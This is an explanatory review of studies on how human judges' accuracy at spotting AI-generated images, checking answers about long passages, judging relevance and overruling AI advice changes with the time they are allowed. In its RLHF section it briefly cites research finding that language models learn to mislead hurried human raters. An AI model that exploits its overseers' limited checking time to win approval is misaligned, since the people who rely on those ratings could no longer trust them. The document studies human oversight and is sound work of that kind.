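# How human accuracy at judging AI outputs changes with the time allowed

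## What a time–accuracy curve is and how it is measured

AI companies pay people to judge their systems' outputs, researchers recruit people to find out how good a system is, and employees check AI-written drafts and programs before anyone relies on them. A judge is a person who decides whether an AI output is correct, genuine or better than another. Judging time is the time the judge spends on one item, from about a second for a picture to several hours for a long piece of work. Accuracy tends to rise with judging time, steeply on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Researchers have often measured this relation for judgements that take a few seconds, less consistently for those that take minutes, and rarely for those that take hours.

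Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on these judgements. Human preferences serve as a proxy because nobody can write down a precise formula for a good answer, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Judges compare or rate the model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those verdicts, and the first model then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. A hurried judge's mistake can therefore end up in the model's behaviour. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) complain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that crowdsourced ratings often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute. Longer judging costs money, and collecting good preference data already costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, according to the 2026 web edition of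 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The curve

A time–accuracy curve plots the share of correct judgements against judging time, for one task and one group of judges. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces such curves to 1911, when Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and sorted the answers by how long each had taken. Accuracy varied with time in an orderly way.

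A simple formula describes the usual shape:

a(t) = A − (A − a0)·exp(−(t − t0)/τ)

Here a(t) is accuracy after t seconds. The starting accuracy, a0, is normally the chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally likely answers. A is the plateau, the accuracy beyond which more time brings no measurable gain. Accuracy stays at a0 until time t0, for example while the judge reads the question. After that, accuracy closes about 63% of the remaining distance to the plateau every τ (tau) seconds, so a smaller τ means a faster rise. Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, use the same curve in slightly different notation, and Heitz calls the shape an "exponential approach to a limit".

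In an invented example, judges must say whether a short AI answer is right or wrong. Their accuracy starts at 50%, stays there for the first 2 seconds, then rises and levels off at 80%, with τ equal to 10 seconds.

| Judging time | Accuracy | Gain from one more second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 50.0% | 2.9 points |
| 12 s | 69.0% | 1.1 points |
| 22 s | 75.9% | 0.39 points |
| 32 s | 78.5% | 0.14 points |
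| 42 s | 79.5% | 0.05 points |

Raising the time limit (the longest judging time allowed per item) from 12 to 22 seconds increases accuracy by seven points, but raising it from 32 to 42 seconds adds less than one.

Detecting that last gain reliably would take nearly 30,000 independent judgements at each of the two times, under the usual statistical conventions. So a reported plateau means that the sample was too small to detect any further gain, and the true curve may still be rising slowly. If τ were 600 seconds instead of 10, these judges would have reached only about 55% after two minutes, and anyone who stopped the experiment there could easily mistake a slow curve for a flat one.

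One way to derive the formula above is to assume that judges search for a decisive clue, such as a wrong date or a sixth finger, and that their chance of finding it in any given second is constant after t0. Judges who have found the clue answer correctly with probability A, and the rest with probability a0. The share still searching at time t is exp(−(t − t0)/τ), where τ is the average search time, and averaging the two groups gives the formula. Psychologists mostly favour a more gradual process, in which people collect noisy evidence until it passes a threshold, and a higher threshold makes them slower and more often right. Heitz reviews attempts to explain laboratory data purely as a mixture of guesses and informed answers and finds them inadequate, partly because wrong answers are sometimes faster than right ones and sometimes slower. The clue search seems to be a better description of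 checking a long AI-written document, though that is a guess.

A time–accuracy curve should be described by how fast it rises as well as where it levels off. In an experiment by Heitz and Engle, people with high and low working memory capacity named the middle letter in a short string, under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder strings, both groups began near chance and appeared to level off at the same accuracy, but one group improved faster. With a single intermediate deadline, the experimenters would have seen one group doing worse and could not have known that a little more time would close the gap.

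All of that work concerns fractions of a second. Applying the formula to reviews of twenty minutes or two hours is convenient, but the laboratory evidence does not justify it, and the formula could fail there for at least two reasons. Judges get tired, and extra time can lead them toward the wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. On items like those the curve can fall, with A below a0, while the average over all items keeps rising.

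Some versions of the formula also fix the plateau at 100%. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* does this in its fit to a task with dots, which covers viewing windows of 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. This may be reasonable for dots, but it is a bad assumption for AI outputs. It makes a low ceiling look like a slow climb, so the reader concludes that judges would stop making errors if they had enough time.

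### Accuracy, false approvals and AUROC

Accuracy should be compared with the score a judge could get without looking at the outputs. Random guessing gives 50% on a two-way choice, but always giving the more common answer often scores higher. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time, so a judge who approved everything would have scored 75% while catching none of the errors.

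This is why the false approval rate matters. It is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as correct, and papers call it the false positive rate. In an invented example, two judges each check 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs.

| | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Accuracy | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Judge 2 | 48 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 80% | 36% |

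The two judges are equally accurate, but Judge 2 passes almost twice as many errors. Accuracy becomes even more misleading if the AI improves. If 90 of every 100 outputs are correct and the judges keep the same habits, Judge 1 still scores 80% while Judge 2 rises to about 93%, so the judge who approves outputs more carelessly looks much better.

Both measures depend on the judge's threshold for rejecting an output. If extra time only makes judges stricter, the false approval rate falls and they reject more good outputs, but they get no better at telling good from bad. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three good outputs suspicion scores of 10, 30 and 60, and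 two bad outputs scores of 50 and 90. The bad output scores higher in five of the six good–bad pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC needs graded ratings, but many studies collect them and then reduce them to right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and counted a judgement as correct if the judge put more than 50% on the right answer, so 51% and 99% counted the same. They also analysed the probabilities directly, which is better practice.

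### Four ways to collect the measurements

In a randomised-time design, the researcher assigns judging times at random. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, let each participant judge five images with no time limit, then randomly showed each further image for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or without limit. Because the times are random, any difference between the conditions is due to time, apart from sampling noise. The design cannot show how accuracy changes beyond the longest limit, and the "no limit" condition has no fixed place on the time axis because people look for as long as they like.

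It also takes many hours when the time limits are long. Baek and Park say the method conventionally requires six to eight time points with about 100 trials each. That takes 35 minutes of judging for limits of one to six seconds, but 350 hours for limits of ten to sixty minutes, more than double the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues' whole human study took. This largely explains why there is so little direct evidence about long reviews.

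With repeated checkpoints, a cheaper method, the researcher asks the same judge for a verdict several times during one review. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, giving a probability before they saw the AI's answer, another after reading it, and a last one after about 20 minutes of online research. This method shows how far a judge's opinion of an item moves during the review. It cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the information that arrived during it (the AI's argument, the search results), and committing to an early answer may influence later ones.

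In self-paced judging, judges decide how long to take. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports on seven people who compared 60 pairs of AI stories, each story about 450 words long, and whose median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Such data are good evidence of how long people take when nobody hurries them, but poor evidence of how extra time affects accuracy, because hard items make people both slower and more often wrong. Heitz similarly objects that any average taken at one self-chosen pace mixes the difficulty of the task with the person's strategy and gives only one point on the curve.

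The last design fixes the time limit and varies something else. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program, then compared judges' accuracy on outputs from the same model before and after RLHF. Judges don't always use all the time allowed, but here they took the full three minutes on the passages and averaged about nine of the ten on the programs. This design can show that a change in the output, or in the help judges get, makes a given limit more or less adequate. It yields only one point on each of two curves, so it can't show whether an accuracy gap at three minutes would close at thirty.

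### Where the right answers come from

All of these designs need a gold label, the answer that researchers treat as true when they score the judges. Wen and colleagues observe that the true label typically comes from experts working without a time limit, often several of them together, while the ratings that developers use in practice come from single people in a hurry. The difference in time is deliberate, because if equally hurried people supplied the labels, a study would measure only whether hurried people agree, and a shared error (a mistake that most judges make on the same item) would be recorded as correct.

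*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a data set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To label the answers, three to five people read each passage in full and answered its 20 questions, which took them about 50 to 60 minutes. The majority answer, counting the question writer's own vote, became the gold label. Other people had 45 seconds to answer each question. The researchers discarded questions that had no clear majority or that most readers found ambiguous, and kept 6,737 of 7,620.

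Even so, the labels can be disputed. When three new readers, again with no time limit, answered a sample of the questions, their majority vote matched the gold label on 93.5% of them, and on only 89.1% of the harder half. Some of the mismatches will be the new readers' mistakes, and some may be mistakes in the labels. Either way, a plateau a few points below 100% on material like this doesn't prove that hurried judges are failing.

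Other kinds of label avoid the problem to different degrees. Wen and colleagues scored programs by running them against tests, an average of 34 per problem, which people had written without a time limit. A program can pass them all and still have a bug that no test covers. Kamali and colleagues had the easiest case, because they generated the fake images themselves and checked the date, photographer and publisher of the real ones. Their labels therefore don't depend on anyone's judgement of how an image looks. Judgements of taste have no correct answer, so researchers can plot agreement between judges but not accuracy. The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agreed with each other only weakly about the stories.

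## Randomised viewing times in seconds: telling AI-generated images from photographs

The clearest curve of accuracy against viewing time for any kind of AI output comes from an experiment by Kamali and colleagues. They asked people to tell AI-generated images from photographs and randomly assigned viewing times of 1 to 20 seconds.

### The experiment

Kamali and colleagues ran the test on a public website, where more than 50,000 people gave nearly 750,000 answers between February and August 2024. The viewing-time results come from the main phase, in which 37,568 people judged images from a set of 599. The set contained 149 real photographs and 450 images generated from written descriptions by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

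The researchers made more than 3,000 fakes and kept those that did not look artificial at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen fakes, generated at least eleven new images from the description behind each one, and put all 482 online without picking the best. The chosen fakes were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. People would probably be more accurate at each viewing time if they were shown ordinary output from the same tools.

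The first five images were untimed. For each later image, the website drew a new viewing time, announced it, and showed the image with a countdown once the judge clicked a button. The site revealed the right answer after every judgement, so the first five images also served as practice. The practice seems to have helped, because people began by calling 63% of images fake and lost most of that bias within a few images.

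Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, describes the random assignment differently, with each person joining one of five groups and keeping the same viewing time throughout, but the paper is the better authority. Either method would make the comparison fair at the start, but people could leave whenever they liked, and drawing a new time for every image makes it less likely that one condition kept the better judges.

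Kamali and colleagues excluded everyone who failed to recognise one blatantly fake image, and the 2% of answers in which the judge reported having seen the image before. They then dropped every image that more than 90% of judges got right, because they wanted to study images with some ambiguity. This removed 68 fakes but only 4 photographs, and they had no matching rule for the hardest images. Including the easy fakes would raise the curve for AI images and probably flatten it, since most people presumably recognise a blatant fake at a glance.

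### The curve from 1 to 20 seconds

| Viewing time | Accuracy on AI images | Gain per extra second | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 72% | – | 72% |
| 5 s | 77% | 1.25 points | 77% |
| 10 s | 80% | 0.6 points | no clear further gain |
| 20 s | 82% | 0.2 points | no clear further gain |
| No limit | about 82% | – | no clear further gain |

The unlimited figure is the 1-second score plus the 10-point gain reported in the paper for unlimited viewing. Sampling noise is a minor concern because the 95% confidence intervals extend less than half a point either side of each average.

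The false approval rate is 100% minus accuracy on the AI images, so judges accepted 28% of the fakes after 1 second and 18% after 20 seconds. Their accuracy on photographs also rose and then held steady, so they were not just growing more suspicious. A standard calculation, which assumes that judges' suspicion of fakes and of photographs follows two bell curves of equal width, gives an AUROC of about 0.80 at 1 second, 0.85 at 5 seconds and 0.88 at 20 seconds.

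Accuracy levels off sooner for photographs than for AI-generated images, probably because a photograph hardly ever contains proof that it is real, while a fake may contain an obvious error such as a hand with six fingers. Finding nothing wrong after 20 seconds is only slightly better reason to trust a photograph than finding nothing wrong after 5. With more time, people may also mistake an odd but genuine detail for a flaw.

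The formula from the previous section needs a change before it fits the AI images. Suppose accuracy started at 50% when the image appeared, reached 72% after 1 second and was heading for a plateau of 82%. Then τ would be less than a second, and judges would be within about a tenth of a point of the plateau after 5 seconds. In fact they were 5 points short. There seem to be two stages: a first impression, worth 22 points above guessing within a second, and a slower search worth another 10. Starting the formula at 1 second describes the search well:

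a(t) = 82 − 10·exp(−(t − 1)/5.7)

This gives accuracies of 77.0% at 5 seconds, 79.9% at 10 and 81.6% at 20. If judges are searching for clues, those who find a flaw after the first second need another 5.7 seconds on average.

The good fit is weak evidence of a plateau, since the formula has three adjustable numbers and the experiment had only five conditions. A rule with no plateau, in which accuracy starts at 72% at 1 second and rises 2.3 points with each doubling of the viewing time, gives 77.3%, 79.6% and 81.9% at 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The two differ more at longer times. After one minute the formula gives 82% and the doubling rule nearly 86%. Only the unlimited condition favours the formula, and many people in it may have stopped looking before 20 seconds. The plateau for photographs is better established, because accuracy was already flat between 5 and 20 seconds of assigned time. Settling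 the question for AI images would require an experiment in which people had to look for a full minute.

### Flaws that take longer to find

Kamali and colleagues sorted the visible flaws in AI images into five types. Three were common: anatomical flaws (extra fingers, an overlong neck), stylistic flaws (waxy skin, the lighting of a film still) and functional flaws, which are objects that could not work or make no sense (a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket). The other two, impossible physics and unlikely social situations, were too rare to compare across viewing times. Members of the team labelled flaws by hand only in the 218 images that fewer than 80% of judges had judged correctly, so the accuracies below are lower than the overall averages.

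| Flaw in the image | 1 s | 5 s | Improvement from 1 s to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 18% |
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 11% |

The paper does not make clear whether the improvements are percentage points or relative increases. If they are percentage points, accuracy with no time limit was 73% for functional flaws, 70% for anatomical flaws and 71% for stylistic flaws. If they are relative increases, it was between 65% and 67% for all three. Either way, accuracy on images with functional flaws starts four or five points below the other two and ends level or slightly higher.

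Kamali and colleagues suggest that a malformed hand or waxy face is easier to spot because it usually belongs to the main subject, and everyone knows what hands and faces look like. A functional flaw is often in a corner of the scene, so the judge has to find the object and then remember how it works. Only 54% of answers were correct for an image with a lopsided, loosely strung tennis racket, compared with 84% for an image of three students with misshapen fingers.

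Judges' written comments fit this pattern. Judges mentioned anatomy in 61% of their comments and function in only 21%, as classified by a language model, although the researchers found functional flaws in 59% of the images they labelled and anatomical flaws in 51%. The comparison is a little uneven because the comments cover all the images, while the labels cover only the hard ones. Many images also had more than one type of flaw, and the researchers did not assign flaws to images at random, so some of the difference in timing may come from the scenes themselves.

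In three images that Kamali and colleagues chose as illustrations, most people missed the flaw after 1 second of viewing but found it after 20. Accuracy rose from 38% to 65% on one, from 44% to 82% on another and from 27% to 70% on the third. These gains are roughly three to four times the average. Accuracy on many other images must have risen very little, either because people recognised them at once or because nobody could find anything wrong however long they looked.

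### How many images fool most people?

Kamali and colleagues also report the share of AI images that judges identified "below random chance", meaning that more people called the image real than fake. This share fell from 43% at 1 second to 30% at 5 seconds, 25% at 10 and 17% at 20, and was also 17% with no time limit.

The 43% is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy of 72%. Even if judges scored just under 50% on all the fooling images, they would need to average about 89% on the rest. If they averaged 40% on the fooling images, they would need 96% on the rest. They would have had to do this after a one-second look, and the researchers had already removed every image that more than 90% of judges got right.

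The paper describes the share as applying to AI images in general, but it makes much more sense as a share of the 218 hard images with labelled flaws. Accuracy on those was between 55% and 60% at 1 second, so 43% of them could easily have fallen below 50%. On that reading, most people misclassified about 94 images at 1 second and 37 at 20 seconds, or 21% and 8% of all 450 fakes. This reading is inferred from the arithmetic, and the definition of the share is also uncertain. In their discussion, Kamali and colleagues describe the same 17% as images that people misclassify "at rates consistent with random guessing", which could include some images slightly above 50%.

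The discrepancy matters because the public summary seems to depend on it. Kellogg Insight says that people could tell real from fake in about five out of every six images, the remainder after subtracting 17%. If the share refers only to the hard images, the figure for the fakes should be nearer eleven in twelve. Either way, people given a short look misjudge the same group of fakes, so a majority vote among them would also get those wrong.

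### Exposures shorter than a second

Most of the rise in accuracy above guessing happens before Kamali's shortest viewing time. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) had already explored that range in *HYPE*, using faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. They searched for the shortest exposure at which a judge could reach 75% accuracy, instead of measuring accuracy at a fixed set of viewing times.

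A staircase procedure sets how long each image appears, starting at 500 milliseconds. Exposures get shorter when the judge keeps answering correctly and longer after mistakes, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Scrambled patterns follow each image so that the judge can't go on examining an afterimage. In theory the exposure settles near the point where the judge is right 75% of the time, and the most frequent exposure becomes that judge's score. Thirty paid judges per generator each judged 450 images, half of them real, in about an hour. Other judges saw 100 images from the same generator with no time limit.

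| Generator and image size | Exposure found by the staircase | Accuracy with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 96% |
| BEGAN, 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 90% |
| ProGAN, 64 pixels | 364 ms | 60% |
| StyleGAN, 64 pixels, typical faces only | 439 ms | 49% |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, all faces | 241 ms | 81% |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, typical faces only | 363 ms | 72% |

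"Typical faces only" means that the researchers restricted StyleGAN to the middle of its range, which gives more convincing but less varied faces.

The ranking is believable, since judges needed longer exposures for the generators that more often fooled people with unlimited time. The exposures are harder to accept. For three of the six, judges with unlimited time were right less than 75% of the time, so no exposure should have been long enough to reach 75%, yet the staircase settled at around 0.4 seconds. The staircase judges saw more images and learned the answer after each one, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain it for a generator whose faces unhurried judges classified correctly 49% of the time. HYPE is good evidence about which generators are more convincing but weak evidence about how accurate people are at a given exposure.

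Where the two measurements agree, they support the idea of a fast first stage. Judges of the unrestricted StyleGAN faces reached roughly 75% accuracy in about a quarter of a second, and only 81% with unlimited time. These faces had little scene around them, though, so there may have been less to search. Zhou and colleagues expected their method to need much longer exposures for text.

### Speech, video and newer generators

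Kamali's fake images were all made with tools available in 2024. Nobody seems to have published an experiment since then that randomly assigns viewing times and uses newer images, video or speech.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* has the closest set-up but used only one exposure, showing each face for 2.75 seconds and playing each voice once. Judges did better than chance on both, and the researchers suggest that longer exposure may not help much. Their result can't show that, because judges who beat chance in under three seconds might still do much better in twenty. By the formula fitted above, Kamali's judges would have been about 75% accurate after 2.75 seconds and would have gained another 7 points with more time.

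For speech, the nearest substitute for viewing time is clip length. *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, used clips of 2 to 11 seconds and found that each extra second improved performance by 0.80%, which its researchers call negligible. If these are percentage points, the gain over the whole range is about 7 points, close to the 8 that Kamali's judges gained between 1 and 10 seconds. But the estimate is shaky, because the researchers' scatter plot shows no visible relationship. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 300 listeners recognised 61% of cloned voices and 67% of real ones, and they were more accurate on longer clips. These gains are not directly comparable with Kamali's, because a longer clip gives the listener more evidence as well as more time, while a picture shows everything at once.

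Newer generators probably lower the accuracy curve on average. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites work by Högemann and colleagues in which detection of AI images fell substantially for more advanced models. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, also concludes that detection gets harder as fakes improve and visible anomalies disappear. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers recognised 79% of AI videos made from a still image but only 43% of those made from a written description. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people working at their own pace averaged 54% accuracy.

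The trend has exceptions. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the most convincing fakes in a Microsoft quiz were made with GANs, the older technology that Zhou and colleagues had tested. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target, because viewers may learn new cues while generators improve. These studies used different images and judges and did not randomise viewing time, so they provide little evidence about the shape of the curve.

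New generators could change the shape of the curve in two ways. If they make the same mistakes in less conspicuous places, τ gets longer and extra seconds help more. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study with an average accuracy of 66%, viewers who missed one of the fakes had spent more of their attention away from the part that was wrong, so extra time might well have helped them. If new generators make fewer mistakes, the plateau drops and extra seconds help less. Accuracy after one second could fall in either case, so a test with a single short exposure would not show which had happened.

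## Experiments with limits from ten seconds to two minutes: documents, answers and AI advice

A judge can take in a picture at a glance but has to read a document line by line. In ten seconds to two minutes, a judge can read a short notice or skim an article, but can't come close to finishing a story of several thousand words. Several experiments with limits in this range, published between 2016 and 2022, used stand-ins for the output of today's AI systems: questions about stories, arguments written by people, search results, and the advice of a small prediction model. Extra time made a large difference in some of these experiments and hardly any in others.

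### Forty-five seconds or a full reading

The widest contrast comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Pang and colleagues used a short time limit to find out which questions people could answer by skimming. Their judges were crowd workers who had passed a reading test. They studied a question and its four answers for as long as they liked, then clicked a button, saw the passage for 40 seconds, and had another 5 seconds to answer. They could use the browser's search function, and a blank answer counted as wrong.

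These judges were right 48.2% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. Workers from the same pool who read the whole passage with no time limit matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped set the label, though a majority vote among fresh readers did no worse. The hurried judges did as well as someone who knew 31% of the answers and guessed the rest, and the unhurried workers did as well as someone who knew 88%.

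The 43-point gap arises somewhere between 45 seconds and a full reading, and Pang and colleagues tested no limit in between. An average passage has about 3,900 words, which take roughly 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reused the same questions, giving people five minutes for each one and an AI assistant to help. The instructions included a warning that five minutes would usually be too short to read the story.

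Part of the gap is by design. Question writers earned a $1.20 bonus for every clear question that most of the five timed judges got wrong, which encouraged them to write questions that are hard to answer by skimming. Ordinary questions about the same passages would probably show a smaller gap.

Even the 48.2% may overstate how much people learned from 40 seconds with the passage. A language model trained on tens of thousands of reading questions scored 43.3% when given only the questions and possible answers. People without that training would presumably do worse, but anyone could probably rule out some wrong answers without the passage. Pang and colleagues did not test people without the passage, so nobody knows how much of the 23 points above chance came from skimming.

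Skimming works when judges can search for a specific detail. The researchers mixed in easy check questions, such as who spoke a particular line, and the same judges answered 83.8% of those correctly.

Timed judges also improved with practice, from an average accuracy of 39.5% in the first of six rounds to 58.4% in the last, with the limit at 45 seconds throughout. Pang and colleagues think the judges developed better ways of searching. The researchers also dropped weak workers between rounds, which would explain some of the rise, but the writers were getting feedback on how to beat the judges, which should have lowered accuracy. The 19-point gain is nearly double what Kamali's judges gained by looking at an AI image for 20 seconds instead of 1. A time–accuracy curve measured on beginners may therefore not hold for the same people after a few rounds of practice.

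### One minute, ninety seconds or two minutes

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge answers better after reading an argument for each one, as they might if an AI system argued both sides. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and kept two of the four answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so chance level was 50%. Human writers supplied the arguments and earned more when judges picked the answer they had argued for.

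Some judges saw only the passage. Others also saw up to three excerpts from it for each answer, which the writers had chosen as evidence. The rest saw the passage, the excerpts and the arguments. In the main study, 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds with this material, then 30 more if they needed it to settle on an answer.

| Condition | Median time used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 69 s | 68.0% |
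| Passage and excerpts | 54 s | 73.3% |
| Passage, excerpts and arguments | 57 s | 71.7% |

The accuracies cover only about half the questions, the ones where both skimmers and people who had read everything were tempted by the wrong answer. The excerpts seem to have helped a little, but the arguments don't seem to have helped at all.

Before this, Parrish and colleagues had run a pilot with 55 other judges and different time limits. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Some judges complained that they could not get through the arguments, so in the second round the limit was 60 seconds for half the questions and 90 for the other half. In the third round it was 90 seconds for half and 120 for the rest.

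In the body of the paper, Parrish and colleagues say that varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference, and that people were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix they describe a small gain from longer limits, most visible when judges had only the passage. The two descriptions are roughly compatible, since judges who have to find the evidence themselves have the most use for another half minute.

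But the pilot is weak evidence either way, because as the limits rose from round to round, judges gained practice and writers learned which arguments had fooled people. Practice, which added about four points over the main study, would make long limits look better than they are, and sharper arguments for wrong answers would make them look worse. Only the comparisons within a single round avoid this problem, and there are two of them, 60 against 90 seconds in the second round and 90 against 120 in the third. No judge had both 60 and 120 seconds in the same round, so those two limits can't be compared this way.

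Many judges may also have ignored the extra time. In the main study the typical judge finished well before the 90 seconds were up, so raising the limit to 120 would not have affected that person. The pay also encouraged haste. Workers received $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a right answer, so someone who took 90 seconds and was right 65% of the time earned about 41 cents a question. If that person spent another 30 seconds on each question, accuracy would have to rise by 34 percentage points to keep hourly earnings level. The pilot gives a rough idea of what happens when an employer lets people paid by the item take longer, but much less evidence of what they could do if they used the full two minutes.

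### Fifteen seconds to judge a search result

People who build search engines pay judges to decide which documents are relevant to which topics. This work resembles checking short AI outputs because judges give yes-or-no verdicts on thousands of items under pressure to go faster. In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 participants judged full documents or short summaries under limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The 15-second limit made judging significantly faster and had no significant effect on its quality.

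*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018), a University of Waterloo thesis, used the same limits with 48 participants and gives much more detail. It may report an earlier run of the same project. Each participant judged 120 newspaper articles on six topics, such as black bear attacks and railway accidents. Half the articles were relevant, according to assessors at NIST, the US standards institute. When the time ran out, the article vanished and the participant still had to give a verdict. Every participant worked under every limit in a balanced order, so differences between the limits do not come from differences between people.

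| Time limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 9.0 s | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 s | 12.3 s | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 s | 17.0 s | 72% | 64% | 23% |

(Rahbariasl smoothed the last two columns slightly, so they do not quite reproduce the accuracies.)

Accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be chance. The equivalent of the false approval rate, in the last column, fell by nearly a quarter, a drop far too large and regular to be chance. An employer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that 15 seconds is as good as 60, even though fewer bad items get through when people have 60 seconds.

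Most of the change seems to come from judges becoming stricter. With more time, they accepted fewer irrelevant articles and also somewhat fewer relevant ones. Rahbariasl says judges became more lenient, but the formula behind this lacks a minus sign, and the acceptance rates show the opposite. Judges may also have become slightly better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones. Their AUROC, estimated with the bell-curve calculation used above for the AI images, was about 0.79, 0.80 and 0.82 at the three limits, but the change in the underlying measure was not statistically significant in Rahbariasl's test.

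The time limits also differed far more than the time judges spent. Raising the limit from 15 to 60 seconds increased the average time only from 9 seconds to 17. Judges overran the 15-second limit on 18% of articles and the 60-second limit on 2%. The table therefore compares average times of 9 and 17 seconds, and a judge who spent a full minute on every article might do better than any of these figures.

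### How much a non-significant difference can establish

"No significant loss of quality" is easy to misread as "no loss of quality". How large a loss could these experiments have missed?

Each of Rahbariasl's 48 judges gave 40 verdicts under each time limit. If all the verdicts were independent, the 2-point difference in accuracy between 15 and 60 seconds would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the shorter limit could lower accuracy by anything from nothing to 5 points. The margin is probably a little wider, because some judges are better than others on particular topics, which means the verdicts are not fully independent.

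With 60 judges and the same number of verdicts each, the margin shrinks only to about 2.6 points. A study of that size would miss a real loss of 3 points about four times in ten. Kamali's judges gained 3 points on AI images between 5 and 10 seconds, and measuring a gain of that size precisely took tens of thousands of people.

To show that a short limit is as good as a long one, researchers should decide beforehand how much loss is tolerable and collect enough verdicts to rule out a larger one. For a tolerable loss of 1 point, Rahbariasl's design would need about 400 judges. It would also need more topics, because average accuracy ranged from 66% on radio waves and brain cancer to 83% on railway accidents, and six topics are a weak basis for claims about other topics.

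Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, compared crowd workers who judged the relevance of documents under various time limits with workers who had no limit. They measured quality by how well the workers' judgements agreed with those of editorial assessors. Time limits improved the judgements, and the best results came at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

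It seems odd that a time limit should help, since workers without one can also stop after 30 seconds. Crowd workers without a deadline may do other things in between or leave the page open, while a countdown keeps them on the task. If so, the "no limit" condition in such a study measures accuracy under a different kind of attention and can't serve as the far end of a time–accuracy curve. The optimum of 25 to 30 seconds is also somewhat uncertain, because the best result among several similar conditions usually owes a little to chance. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that short limits must harm judgments in ways that go unnoticed on this kind of task.

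### Time to overrule an AI's advice

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who have seen an AI's answer need time to decide whether to overrule it. The researchers asked 47 crowd workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a course, given ten facts such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. The workers also saw the prediction of a simple statistical model. To make the workers trust the model, the researchers told them it was 85% accurate and gave them 15 practice cases in which it was that accurate.

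In the real test, each worker judged 36 cases in four blocks, with limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case. The blocks came in random order. Workers could not move on before the time was up, which removed the temptation to hurry that affected the other experiments. They could still decide early and wait, and only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time.

In eight of the cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Workers approved this false advice 52% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 33% of the time when they had 25. The estimated drop is about one percentage point per extra second, but it is rough because there were so few workers (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8 points).

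On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the model only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The advice was right in 21 of the 36 cases (58.3%), so seven of the unaltered predictions must have been wrong. Even if every disagreement had been on one of those seven, people would have caught only about 40% of them.

The planted errors were probably easier to catch because the researchers made them from cases the model had gotten right. In those cases the facts on the screen pointed to the true answer, so a worker who ignored the advice and looked at the facts had a good chance of finding it. When the model made its own mistakes, the facts had usually pointed to the wrong answer, and they could mislead a person as they had misled the model.

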